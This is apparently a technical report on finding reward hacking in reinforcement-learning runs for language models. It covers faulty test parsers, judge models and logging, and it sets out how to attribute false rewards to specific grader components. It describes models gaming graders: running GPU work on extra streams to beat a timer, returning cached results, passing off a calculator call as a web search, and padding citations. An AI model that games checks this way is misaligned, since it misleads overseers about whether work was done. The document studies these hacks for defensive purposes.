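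SWE-bench is a benchmark in which models repair real bugs in open-source Python projects. The harness applies the model's changes, known as a patch, and runs the project's tests. A parser then searches the test log for text patterns that show which tests passed. *UTBoost* (2025) found that the parser missed many tests, including some whose log entries ran over several lines. A patch could fail one of these tests and still count as a pass. With a repaired parser, the researchers found 64 wrong patches that had counted as passes in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified, two subsets of the benchmark.

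Other wrong patches pass because no test covers the mistake. *UTBoost* also used a language model to write additional tests and found 36 tasks whose original tests were insufficient. In all, it identified 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes. The corrections affected 40.9% of leaderboard entries for Lite and 24.4% for Verified. *SWE-ABS*, a 2026 study that strengthened the tests further, concluded that one in five passing solutions was wrong.

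A rollout can receive the same false positive because the parser missed a failing test or because the test suite lacked a test that would have failed. Fixing the parser helps every task that uses it, while writing a new test usually helps only one, so the record should identify the parser and the test suite separately. It should also include how many tests ran and how many the parser read, since a difference would show that the parser missed some.

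Both studies found these errors by re-examining finished patches, so neither shows that a model learned to exploit the parser during training. But a training environment that reused the parser would have the same fault, and training could then reinforce any behavior that made the parser more likely to miss failing tests.

A test run may finish normally, run out of time, crash or stop early, and a model can exploit how the harness handles these endings. Baker and colleagues (2025) observed a reasoning model in training at OpenAI exploiting a harness that treated a normal program exit as evidence that the tests had passed, even when they hadn't run. A record that contains only "passed" would hide this, but adding the exit path and the number of completed tests would separate these rollouts from those in which the tests ran and passed.

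The record should include the sandbox image because the same program can behave differently on different software. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), a company's account of its own system, describes a GPU program that appeared to run 104 times faster than the original. The program was reading meaningless data, but it passed the checks until Wafer added a test for consistent output. Wafer found the problem in an evaluation, not in training. Whether such a program runs at all depends on the installed version of ROCm, AMD's GPU software. Images can also contain files that reveal the solution, such as the project history left exposed in some SWE-bench tasks.

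### The clock in CUDA-L1

A flaw in timing code had a much larger effect during training. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model to write faster programs for NVIDIA's graphics processors. They used KernelBench, a benchmark with 250 tasks: 100 single operations such as matrix multiplication, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete neural networks. Each task supplies a working program, and the model has to write a faster one that gives the same results. The reward was based on the speed-up:

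speed-up = time taken by the supplied program / time taken by the model's program

A graphics processor can run several queues of operations at once. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, calls these queues streams. KernelBench's timing routine recorded a program's start and end only on the main stream. The model learned to write programs that did some of their work on other streams, so the timer could stop before the work had finished.

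In the first version of the training, 82 of 250 generated implementations (32.8%) evaded the timer in this way, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold, although the computation itself was no faster. After the researchers fixed the training procedure, the mean speed-up was 3.12-fold and the median was 1.42-fold.

The paper calls the 250 "RL-generated implementations", so the 32.8% is a share of programs. It may also be a share of tasks, because KernelBench has exactly 250 tasks and the researchers probably counted one program for each, but the paper doesn't confirm this. Either way, it isn't a share of all the attempts the model made during training. DeepReinforce, the company behind the work, repeats the count of 82 in its blog post *CUDA-L1* (2025). The post also says that over 30% of implementations attempted "some form of reward hacking", which is probably a looser statement of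 the same figure.

The inflated speed-up was visible because the faulty routine timed every task in the benchmark. Someone still had to find the cause, and Li, Sun and colleagues note that detecting such hacks often requires careful human inspection. If the same routine had timed only a few tasks in each of many environments, no average might have looked implausible enough to prompt an inspection.

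The repair stops the clock only after all the streams have finished. The researchers found that changing the prompt alone wasn't enough. Their corrected routine also checks whether a program has created additional streams, which gives a natural branch to log. An auditor could use the log entry to decide which programs to examine first, but not as proof of cheating, because streams have legitimate uses. One of the company's own examples, a neural network that runs 3.4 times faster, creates a separate stream as part of a genuine optimisation.

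The model found two other hacks in the same benchmark. In one, it reduced settings such as the batch size, so the program had less work to do. In the other, it stored earlier results and returned them when a new input occupied the same memory address as an old one. These results were usually wrong for the new input, but a few fell within the comparison function's error tolerance. The three hacks exploited the clock, the task settings and the comparison function, but a log entry of only "KernelBench harness" would have grouped them together.

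The comparison function's settings matter too, because two runs marked "correct" may have been held to very different standards. According to the researchers, earlier work compared outputs on only five random inputs. They considered that too few and used 1,000.

*Kevin* (2025) also trained a model on KernelBench, using 180 of the tasks, and found that a model could fool the harness by copying the supplied program instead of writing a new one. It added strict rule-based checks to prevent this. Such checks also decide rewards, so the log should record which of them a rollout failed.

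The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has since revised KernelBench. *KernelBench v0.1* explains that dozens of the original problems ran in microseconds, so launching a program could take longer than the calculation being timed. The lab changed the problem sizes so that tasks in the first two groups take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100. It also repaired tasks with uninformative outputs, including some that gave the same result whatever the input, and added an option to test programs on more varied random inputs.

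The lab also suggests comparing results with the physical limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and an H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision. Any program that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds must therefore be wrong or mistimed. This check could catch extreme stream hacking, but a slow program could appear several times faster than it was without exceeding the limit. The post lists timing on the wrong stream as a common hack, but none of the changes it announces directly fixes the problem.

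These revisions are a good reason to log the benchmark version. The running time of one simple operation rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, so speed-ups from the old and new versions shouldn't be on the same chart.

### Judge models and their prompts

A judge model can make the same mistake on unrelated questions. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that judges often accepted responses with no answer in them, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, even though the judges' prompts included the correct answer. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang et al., 2025) reported similar weaknesses in judges for mathematics. It also found that models exploited these weaknesses in training, which raised the reward without a matching improvement in the answers.

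These are real examples of highly universal errors, because the same empty response can succeed on many prompts. The multiplication experiments suggest that training is more likely to amplify such errors.

The record should identify the judge model, its prompt version and the parser that extracts its verdict. The same model can be more lenient with a differently worded prompt, and a company that hosts a judge may update it without changing its name. It also helps to log why the judge was called. In the INTELLECT-3 run, the judge saw only answers that the rules had rejected, so every answer it accepted overturned an earlier decision. If the judge in a run like this overturned 5% of rejections at the start and 30% later, the model being trained might have found a weakness in the judge, or it might have adopted a correct format that the rules couldn't read. An auditor could start by reading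 a sample of the overturned answers, which would be difficult to collect if the log didn't show why the judge was called.

### Rewards for using tools

Some rewards depend on how the model worked as well as on its answer. A developer might add a small bonus for searching the web so that the model learns to look things up. If the log contains only the total reward, nobody can tell how much of it came from the bonus.

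OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1 called calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator but presented the action as a search. An earlier OpenAI post by Williams, Raymond and Carroll (2025) traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The behaviour carried over from training into ordinary conversations with users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

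The behaviour persisted in later models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*) measured it at 11.0 per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. These rates don't show whether the original bug was still responsible.

The researchers had tried to predict the GPT-5.4 rate by having the model write the next response in earlier conversations. Their prediction of 1.7 per 100,000 was about 21 times too low, and they attributed most of the error to differences between the test setup and the real product. In retrospect, an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. The low forecast for GPT-5.4 shows that such tests can reveal a behaviour and still give a very inaccurate estimate of how common it is.

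Logging each part of the reward separately could have exposed the problem earlier. If the reward for tool use rises while the task reward stays flat, someone should read the tool calls. The log should include the tool's name, the number of calls and the bonus for each call. It should also include what the model asked the tool to do, because a calculation sent to a browser would otherwise look like any other successful call.

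### Rules that discard or change rewards

Training software often removes rollouts before they can affect the model. It may drop attempts that ran out of time, or mask them, keeping them in the log but excluding them from the update. *Dr. Kernel*, a 2026 study of training models to write programs for graphics processors, rejects samples based on measurements of how each program runs. This can defend against hacking, but any such rule also changes the averages.

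Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 rollouts and the software discards 20 of the 60 failures. The measured pass rate rises from 40% to 50% (40 of 80), although the model hasn't improved. The discarded failures also no longer receive a negative advantage, so training wouldn't discourage a model that learned to fail in a way that gets its rollouts discarded. The log should keep each discarded rollout, with the name of the rule that discarded it and the reward it would have received.

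In CUDA-L1, the rules mainly dealt with noisy timing. CUDA-L1 divided the measurements for each program into seven groups and discarded the evaluation if the groups varied too much. If a program appeared more than three times faster than the original, or more than twice as fast as the previous best, CUDA-L1 measured it again on another graphics processor and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. Repeating the measurement corrects for a noisy machine but not for faulty timing code, because a program that does work the timing code doesn't measure on one processor would probably do the same on the other. The log should therefore identify the machine and the timing code separately.

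The researchers also used a second language model to look for hacks whenever the reward rose sharply. It identified the known kinds of hack over 60% of the time, so it could have missed up to 40% of them. A hack that raised rewards only slightly might not have triggered the check. The checker is itself a grader component, and its decision on the same program may change during a run because it receives similar cases from a growing database.

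Another defence limited how much any one program could influence training. The software subtracted the average reward, divided by the standard deviation and capped the result at 1.5. Two programs past that limit got the same reward, even if one appeared 5 times faster and the other 100 times faster. This reduces the damage from a false measurement, but it also removes the implausible number that might have led someone to notice the error. Logging the reward both before and after the adjustment preserves that number.

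### What was in the prompt

A prompt can change the reward by telling the model how to format its answer, since the format may determine which parser branch reads the answer, or by encouraging particular behaviour. The record should therefore identify the template and its version, along with any persona, example or extra instruction that the software added.

CUDA-L1's prompts changed throughout training. Each one showed the model earlier programs with their scores and asked it to write a better one. The selection favoured high scores, so a program that had evaded the timer could have become an example for later attempts. The researchers didn't measure whether this happened. If it did, the hack had a second way to spread, besides changes to the model's weights. An auditor could check for this only if the log identified the examples in each prompt.

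### How finely to divide the groups

A grader's name is often too coarse a record to expose a fault in one of its branches. Suppose the last-line parser in the 40-environment run reads 4,000 answers in each logging window and uses its fallback branch for 200 of them. If the pass rate on those 200 answers rises from 10% to 90%, the parser's overall pass rate rises by four points. The faulty parser was hard to notice within each environment because the rise there was equally modest. Each environment has about five fallback answers per window, so its pass rate would rise by 0.4 points.

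Recording every path through the code would split the rollouts into groups that are too small. A parser that makes 12 independent yes-or-no decisions can have up to 4,096 paths, many of which would have only one or two rollouts, or none. Grouping rollouts by combinations of components creates small groups almost as quickly. Six parser branches, two comparison functions, three exit paths, four sandbox images, two judge prompts and five templates give 1,440 combinations. If 40,000 rollouts were spread evenly among them, each would have about 28.

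The log can be more detailed than the charts. Grouping by one item at a time would give 22 groups in that example instead of 1,440, and the average template would have 8,000 rollouts. If one template looked suspicious, an auditor could then divide only that template's rollouts by parser branch.

A developer still has to decide which branches to name. Two paths that differ only in how they remove spaces can usually share a name. A separate name makes sense for any branch that falls back on a guess when the expected answer is missing, treats an error as a pass, overrides another component or skips a check. Most parsers and harnesses have only a few such branches. Where two paths share a name, an auditor can rerun the grader on the saved outputs with more detailed logging if the old parser, sandbox image and judge are still available.

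## Grouping training metrics by grader and component

Once the log records which components scored each rollout, a dashboard can plot a curve for every parser branch, judge prompt, exit path and template, alongside the usual curve for every environment. Several useful signals can be plotted directly from the log with almost no effort. They can direct an auditor to a component, but to show that its rewards are false, the auditor has to check a sample of the outputs it scored against a reference.

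### Signals from the training log

A change in a component's pass rate is better evidence of a reward hack than the level, because components serve different tasks. For example, a parser that reads competition mathematics will have a lower pass rate than one that reads school arithmetic. The change is especially informative if the pass rate of other answers in the same environments doesn't change with it, as in the 40-environment run.

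But a pass rate can also change because the mix of tasks has changed. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online service whose overall success rate fell while the rate in each of its two data centres rose. The overall rate fell because the less reliable centre had started to handle far more of the traffic. Similarly, suppose a parser reads 500 answers to easy prompts, of which 60% pass, and 500 answers to hard prompts, of which 20% pass. Its overall pass rate is 40%. If the training software later samples 800 easy prompts and 200 hard ones, the pass rate rises to 52%, although the model is no better at either kind. Tracking the pass rate on a fixed set of prompts avoids this problem.

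Changes in sampling can also hide a hack. If the software stops sampling prompts that the model always passes, a prompt on which a hack works every time disappears from the pass rate. Each component therefore needs a separate count of the prompts on which every attempt now passes. A sudden increase in this count is worth investigating, though the tasks may just have become easy for the model.

Another useful curve is the share of a component's rollouts that take a rare branch. If a parser's fallback branch handled 5% of its answers last week and 15% this week, the model has started writing its answers differently. That might be a harmless formatting habit, so it helps to also plot the share of rollouts that take the branch and pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, uses a similar measure called the "Hacked Resolved" rate, which is the percentage of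 attempts that pass the grader and match a list of known shortcuts. The researchers update the list during training because a model may discover shortcuts that nobody anticipated. Without this monitoring, the grader's pass rate could stay high while the share of clean solutions fell.

Output length sometimes reveals a hack. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, lists an experiment with a yes-or-no judge in which 88% of the false positives were empty outputs, a pattern that would have been visible in a plot of length. Other hacks leave length almost unchanged. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) provides a clear example.

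The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of automated access policies. Each policy allows or blocks a request using ten facts about it, such as the user's role, and the model had to cite the facts that determined the decision. A program can calculate exactly which facts those are, so the researchers could train with a defective grader and still compute the true reward of every rollout. The table shows one run with each of five graders. The true scores are for new cases, and the model's true score before training was 0.731.

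| Grader used in training | Final training reward | Final true score | Steps with nothing to learn from | Facts cited, start to end | Words, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.838 | 11 of 150 | 5.3 to 3.9 | 65 to 54 |
| No penalty for citing irrelevant facts | 1.00 | 0.667 | 68 of 150 | 6.0 to 7.5 | 65 to 57 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 1.00 | 0.714 | 137 of 150 | 6.2 to 4.6 | 73 to 54 |
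| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.62 | 0.875 | 16 of 150 | 5.0 to 3.3 | 62 to 41 |
| Misreads 15% of citations at random | 0.52 | 0.678 | 0 of 150 | 5.8 to 4.3 | 71 to 51 |

With the second grader, the model learned to cite nearly everything. Its explanations became shorter, much as they did with the exact grader, so a chart of length would have looked normal. But the number of facts cited rose, while it fell with the other four graders. This suggests plotting an extra curve for each component that counts whatever the model could add to its output without a penalty from that component.

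The grader that checked only the decision gave the model nothing to learn from on most steps, because nearly every attempt got the decision right and earned the same reward, regardless of its reasons. Easy tasks have the same effect. When the researchers trained on real access policies, even the exact grader gave the model nothing to learn from on 85 of 150 steps.

### The gap between reward and a reference check

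Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training log alone can't reveal whether a grader is accepting wrong answers. The grader can give the same rewards in two copies of a run even if every accepted answer is correct in one copy and some are wrong in the other. The model then receives the same updates in both, so nothing in the log differs systematically between them, however detailed it is. An alarm based only on the log therefore goes off equally often in both copies, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

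The proof assumes that the grader's decisions are the only information about correctness. An auditor usually knows more, such as how quickly a model is likely to improve, and can often recognise a wrong answer by reading it. Curves from the log can therefore still help the auditor decide where to look, but the evidence of an error has to come from outside the grader.

A reference check supplies that evidence. For n sampled rollouts, the reward gap is

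gap = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − cᵢ)

where rᵢ is the training reward of rollout i and cᵢ is 1 if the reference check finds that the model did the task and 0 otherwise. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests graders for flaws before training, calls a similar quantity the reward-correctness gap. It also counts the cases in which the training grader accepts an answer and the stricter one rejects it.

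The number of answers that only the training grader accepts matters because opposite errors cancel in the gap between the two acceptance rates. Suppose the training grader accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and the reference check accepts 550, a gap of five percentage points. They might both accept only 500 of the same answers, so the grader alone accepts another 100 and the reference check alone accepts another 50. The possible false positives would then be 10% of all answers, twice the gap.

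EleutherAI's coding problems have a separate insecure verifier for each exploit type and a secure verifier for comparison. The training software logs the average difference between the insecure and secure verifiers' rewards as `reward_gap`. In EleutherAI's published example run, the gap grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward.

Some of that gap arose because some insecure verifiers also had too few tests. They passed buggy programs that didn't use the planted exploits, while the secure verifier caught the bugs. EleutherAI found that such programs accounted for many of the apparent hacks. A gap shows only that two graders gave different results, so someone still has to read a sample of those cases to learn why.

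The gap at the start of training is a useful baseline. The weak programming tests in Zhang's experiment inflated the reward by about 8 points, and a chart that began at step 200 would not have shown that the false positives were there from the start. A growing gap is more worrying, particularly if the share of false positives is also rising on individual prompts.

Before training, Zhang also measured how weak the tests were. The untrained model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and Zhang flagged those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The rate of flagged solutions predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. Grouping the same 16 solutions by component would give each component a starting gap. Li and colleagues similarly recommend checking whether the model already gives the wrong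 answers a grader accepts across many prompts.

Another way to separate old errors from new ones is to look only at recent gains. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions. A judge model marked each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Every 25 steps, the researchers found the criteria that an answer now met according to the training judge but hadn't met at the previous check. Their exploitation rate is

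exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

The reference judges were three stronger models from different companies. With a weak training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These figures probably understate exploitation because a criterion counted toward the rate only if all three reference judges rejected it. The reference judges also make mistakes, although they agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

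The panel missed some flaws because it used the same rubric as the training judge. In another comparison, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges that rated the answers without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. This is a reason for the reference check to share no component with the suspected grader. Using a stronger judge may not be enough, because although the weak training judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same.

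Running reference checks on every rollout is usually impractical, so they need a sample. A random sample of 400 from 40,000 rollouts would contain only about two from a fallback branch that handled 200. Checking 50 accepted rollouts from every branch is more useful. If the check finds no errors in 50, probably fewer than 6% of the branch's accepted rollouts are false positives. If the true share is 40%, the check should find about 20. Estimating the gap also requires a smaller sample of rejected rollouts, and any estimate for the whole run has to weight each branch by its size.

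A large gap doesn't always harm training. Arunkumar and colleagues' grader with a missing rule gave rewards that were 0.31 too low on average at the end of training, yet the model trained with it did as well as those trained with the exact grader. The grader that misread citations at random had a gap half as large but made the model worse. GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, so ranking them in the wrong order matters more than scoring them all too low.

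Selection error is the probability that a grader prefers the worse of two outputs, with ties counting as half. The grader that checked only the decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, while the grader that ignored irrelevant facts had a selection error of 0.208. In a second implementation, selection error still helped to identify harmful graders, but the damage was much smaller, so an auditor can't use it to predict the size of the loss. An auditor could calculate selection error separately for each component, using pairs of attempts at the same prompt that already have reference results.

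### Separating components that occur together

Grouping by one component at a time can make the wrong one look faulty. Suppose template T asks for the answer on the last line, and parser P reads most of those answers. Of 2,000 rollouts, 800 use both P and T, 200 use only P, 200 use only T, and 800 use neither. In this first case, P is faulty and T has no effect.

| Passes | Template T | Other templates | All templates |
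|---|---|---|---|
| Parser P | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Other parsers | 80 of 200 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| All parsers | 720 of 1,000 (72%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) |

A chart by template would show a pass rate of 72% with T and 48% without it. The 24-point gap exists only because prompts with T usually go to parser P. Comparing templates within each parser removes the gap, since the pass rate is 80% when P reads the answer and 40% when another parser does, with or without T.

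In the second case, the template encourages a particular ending that only parser P misreads, so the hack needs both.

| Passes | Template T | Other templates | All templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser P | 640 of 800 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |
| Other parsers | 80 of 200 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| All parsers | 720 of 1,000 (72%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 1,120 of 2,000 (56%) |

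The charts by parser and by template now show the same contrast, 72% against 40%. Neither shows that the other component is also necessary. Only the crossed table shows that all the extra passes are in one cell.

With more components, a regression can make these comparisons together. For two components, it has the form

pass rate = task effect + a·P + b·T + c·P·T

where P and T are 1 if the rollout used that component and 0 otherwise. The task effect is the pass rate expected without either component, which is 40% in both tables. In the first table, a is 40 points and the other two coefficients are zero. In the second, a and b are zero, and c, the interaction, is 40 points. Without the interaction, the best fit to the second table gives 20 points each to the parser and the template. It predicts a pass rate of 76% with both components, 56% with either one alone and 36% with neither, so it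 is wrong for every cell. For pass rates near 0% or 100%, the same terms usually work better as effects on the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because added points can push a predicted pass rate past its limits.

The task effect stops a component from looking suspicious merely because it serves easy tasks. It also creates a difficulty. If every attempt at a task uses the same parser, the regression can't tell an easy task from a lenient parser. The auditor can instead compare two periods of training:

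pass rate = task effect + period effect + d·P·(later period)

The coefficient d measures how much more the pass rate rose on parser P's tasks than on the others. A lenient parser that never changed would have a d of zero. This method therefore finds a growing hack but not one that was fully established before the first period, while the reference check can find both.

No regression can separate components that always occur together. If parser P reads every prompt with template T and no others, two of the four cells are empty, and the data fit a faulty parser as well as they fit a faulty template. Nearly empty cells aren't much better. With 990 rollouts in each large cell and 10 in each small one, the difference between templates within parser P would have a margin of error of about 25 points.

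More data of the same kind won't help much to separate the effects of the template and the parser, but the developer can vary them independently. Giving a random 5% of prompts a different template would supply the missing combinations if parser P still read their answers. Rescoring saved outputs with another parser can also separate the effects. Until then, the log should list the template and parser together as the suspected cause, not either one alone.

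### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Some suspected causes are features of the output, such as a stock phrase, a summary table or an answer that triggers the parser's fallback branch. Since a model makes several attempts at each problem, an auditor can compare attempts at the same problem with and without the feature. This keeps differences in difficulty between problems from skewing the comparison.

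Suppose a model often ends with a summary table on easy problems and seldom does on hard ones.

| Problem | With a summary table | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 12 pass (75%) | 3 of 4 pass (75%) |
| Hard | 1 of 4 pass (25%) | 3 of 12 pass (25%) |
| Both together | 10 of 16 pass (62.5%) | 6 of 16 pass (37.5%) |

The pooled figures suggest that the table is worth 25 points. Within each problem, it is worth nothing.

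The calculation should be separate for each reward signal. For signal k, it is

contrast for k = average over problems of (mean of k with the feature − mean of k without it)

A feature might have no effect on the correctness reward but add 0.2 to a judge's style score. Random variation in correctness could easily hide that bonus in the total reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) used this kind of contrast to find the reward signal behind a verbal habit.

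Attempts with the feature may score higher because they are better, so a positive contrast doesn't prove that the grader is at fault. For example, a model that checks its work may write "let me verify" and also make fewer mistakes. Recalculating the contrast with reference results tests whether the attempts are better. If attempts with the feature score 30 points higher in training but 5 points lower on the reference check, the grader inflates the contrast by 35 points.

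The contrast uses only problems that have attempts both with and without the feature. If a feature appears in 1% of outputs and the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, about 15% of problems will have at least one attempt with it, so an auditor may need to combine many training steps. If a hack appears in every attempt, there are no attempts without the feature to compare, but saved rollouts from earlier in training can supply them. The contrast also can't test a parser or template that is the same for every attempt at a problem, so the crossed tables are more useful for those.

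### Searching over combinations

An auditor can cross-tabulate a few suspect columns, but a log with dozens of columns has too many combinations to inspect by hand. Operators of large online services have a similar problem when revenue or reliability suddenly changes. At Microsoft, Bhagwan, Kumar and colleagues (2016) developed an early method for this problem in *Adtributor*. *RiskLoc* (2022) calls it the pioneering work in the area.

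Adtributor looks for a set of values, such as certain browsers or data centres, that accounts for most of a change. It favours small sets among those that account for enough of the change, then chooses the one whose contribution changed most unexpectedly. For example, an advertising system's forecast revenue is $100, but its actual revenue is $50. One data centre accounts for $47 of the shortfall, but its share of revenue is 94%, as forecast. Mobile phones and tablets account for $49 of the shortfall, and their share is 2% instead of the forecast 50%. Adtributor therefore selects the device type, which points to the real cause, an error that stopped advertisements from appearing on those devices.

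For the same reason, heavy use alone is not evidence against a component. A parser that reads 90% of answers will account for about 90% of any general improvement. The parser becomes suspect if its share of passes grows faster than its share of rollouts.

Bhagwan and colleagues report that Adtributor was more than 95% accurate on 128 alerts from a real advertising system. They found that faults involving several kinds of attribute were very rare in that system, so Adtributor considers only one kind at a time. It would miss the joint cause in the second parser-and-template table.

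*Generic and Robust Root Cause Localization for Multi-Dimensional Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes PSqueeze, a method that can search combinations of attributes. It assumes that a single fault changes everything it affects by the same proportion. If orders from Beijing fall by half on each of two internet providers, the fault is probably in Beijing. PSqueeze first groups the smallest cells of the data by how much they changed. For each group, it looks for a description that covers those cells and excludes normal ones. It tries single attributes first, then pairs and triples, and stops when a description fits well enough.

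Pass rates can break the assumption that a hack changes a metric by the same proportion in every group. If a hack makes every answer pass, a pass rate that started at 40% grows by a factor of 2.5, while one that started at 80% grows by a factor of 1.25. Failure rates fit the assumption better, because a hack that turns half of each group's failures into passes halves the failure rate in both groups.

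PSqueeze also warns its operators when no available description fits well, because the cause may be an attribute that nobody recorded. In a training run, such a warning might mean that the log lacks a parser branch or a template version. The check had a reported F1 score of 0.90, where 1 would mean no missed causes and no false warnings. Most of the tests used faults simulated to follow the equal-proportion rule, so real faults may be harder to find. The tests also excluded faults that two descriptions covered almost equally well. A regression has the same limit, since it can't separate the effects of two components that always occur together.

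Fairness research provides another set of search methods. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel et al., 2017) gives the example of a classifier that approves only black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it approves half of each sex and half of each race. A breakdown by sex or race alone therefore shows no disparity, although the classifier rejects every black woman and every white man.

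A search that checks combinations only when one of their components looks suspicious would miss this pattern. Most hacks are easier to find, because extra passes in one cell raise the average for both of its components unless passes fall elsewhere. The rise may still be too small to notice if the cell holds only a small share of each component's data, so searching all pairs of components is worthwhile when the log is small enough.

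Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst subgroup is as hard as a standard learning problem that no known method solves quickly in every case. Ordinary learning methods often work on such problems in practice, so an auditor could train a small decision tree to predict, from the component columns, which rollouts passed unexpectedly. Each path through the tree would describe a group to examine.

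*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) introduced a more direct search called bias scan. It compares actual outcomes with predicted probabilities and looks for the subgroup where they differ most, with a penalty for complicated descriptions. For a training run, the prediction could be each task's pass rate at an earlier checkpoint. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) explains how the search stays manageable. The search holds all but one attribute fixed, finds the best set of values for the remaining one, and moves to the next attribute until the score stops improving. It repeats this from several random starting points because any one attempt may stop at a subgroup that isn't the best. An attribute with 20 values has more than a million possible subsets, but putting the values in the right order leaves only about 20 to check.

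Tools for testing machine-learning models use similar searches. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) starts with groups that share one property and adds properties level by level, so it finds simple descriptions first. *AutoSlicer* (2022) lets the user set a minimum group size and can compare each group with the same group under a baseline model. In training, the baseline could be an earlier checkpoint, which would prevent a group of hard tasks from looking abnormal just because its pass rate is low.

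Searching many groups produces false alarms. The six logged items in the earlier example have a total of 22 values, which form 195 pairs across items. Testing all 217 groups (the single values and the pairs) at the usual 5% level would produce about 11 false alarms in every logging window, even with no hacks. Requiring a difference of about 3.7 standard errors instead of 2 would reduce the chance of any false alarm to roughly 5%. The faulty parser in the 40-environment run would easily exceed that threshold. For less obvious cases, an auditor can search one half of the rollouts and test any suspicious groups on the other half.

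A group can be real and still have the wrong description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model may do badly on an automatically discovered group but not on all the examples that fit the group's description. For example, a search might return 60 suspicious rollouts that all seem to involve unit conversion. Before blaming the unit-conversion code, an auditor should collect every rollout that used it and check whether those rollouts also have an unusual gap.

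## Finding prompt styles that recur across tasks

A search over logged columns can only find groups that some column describes. Parsers and judge prompts are easy to log because they are named pieces of software. Wording is harder to log. A persona has a name if the developer added it on purpose, but prompts can also resemble one another because they came from the same website or rewriting tool, which the log may not record.

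### Styles that already have a label

Besides the template and persona, the log needs columns for the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and the requested answer format, because one persona may appear with several formats. An auditor can then chart and cross-tabulate these columns in the same way as the columns for parsers or judges.

*Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI's account of the creature words in its models, is the best public example of what such a breakdown can do. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include both words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, though the words were still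 not common enough to seem alarming.

The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a connection to one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The "Nerdy" personality had a system prompt that told the model to be a playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with this personality as without it:

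(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A playful prompt tends to make any model use playful words, so this ratio alone didn't show that training was responsible. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs from the same task. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

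OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring the creature words. If the reward had no preference either way and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would favour the creature words about 1% of the time. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly convincing even if the audit was small. The post also omits the size of the bonus, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much extra reward the creature words received.

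Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In an invented example, both rates might triple, from 2% to 6% of responses with the prompt and from 0.03% to 0.09% without it. On a chart with a single axis, the line for responses without the prompt would look flat.

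In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar spillover from one action to another. They trained a model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, with a bonus of 0.02 for each message it sent during the movement phases. The model learned to send duplicate messages, but it also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing.

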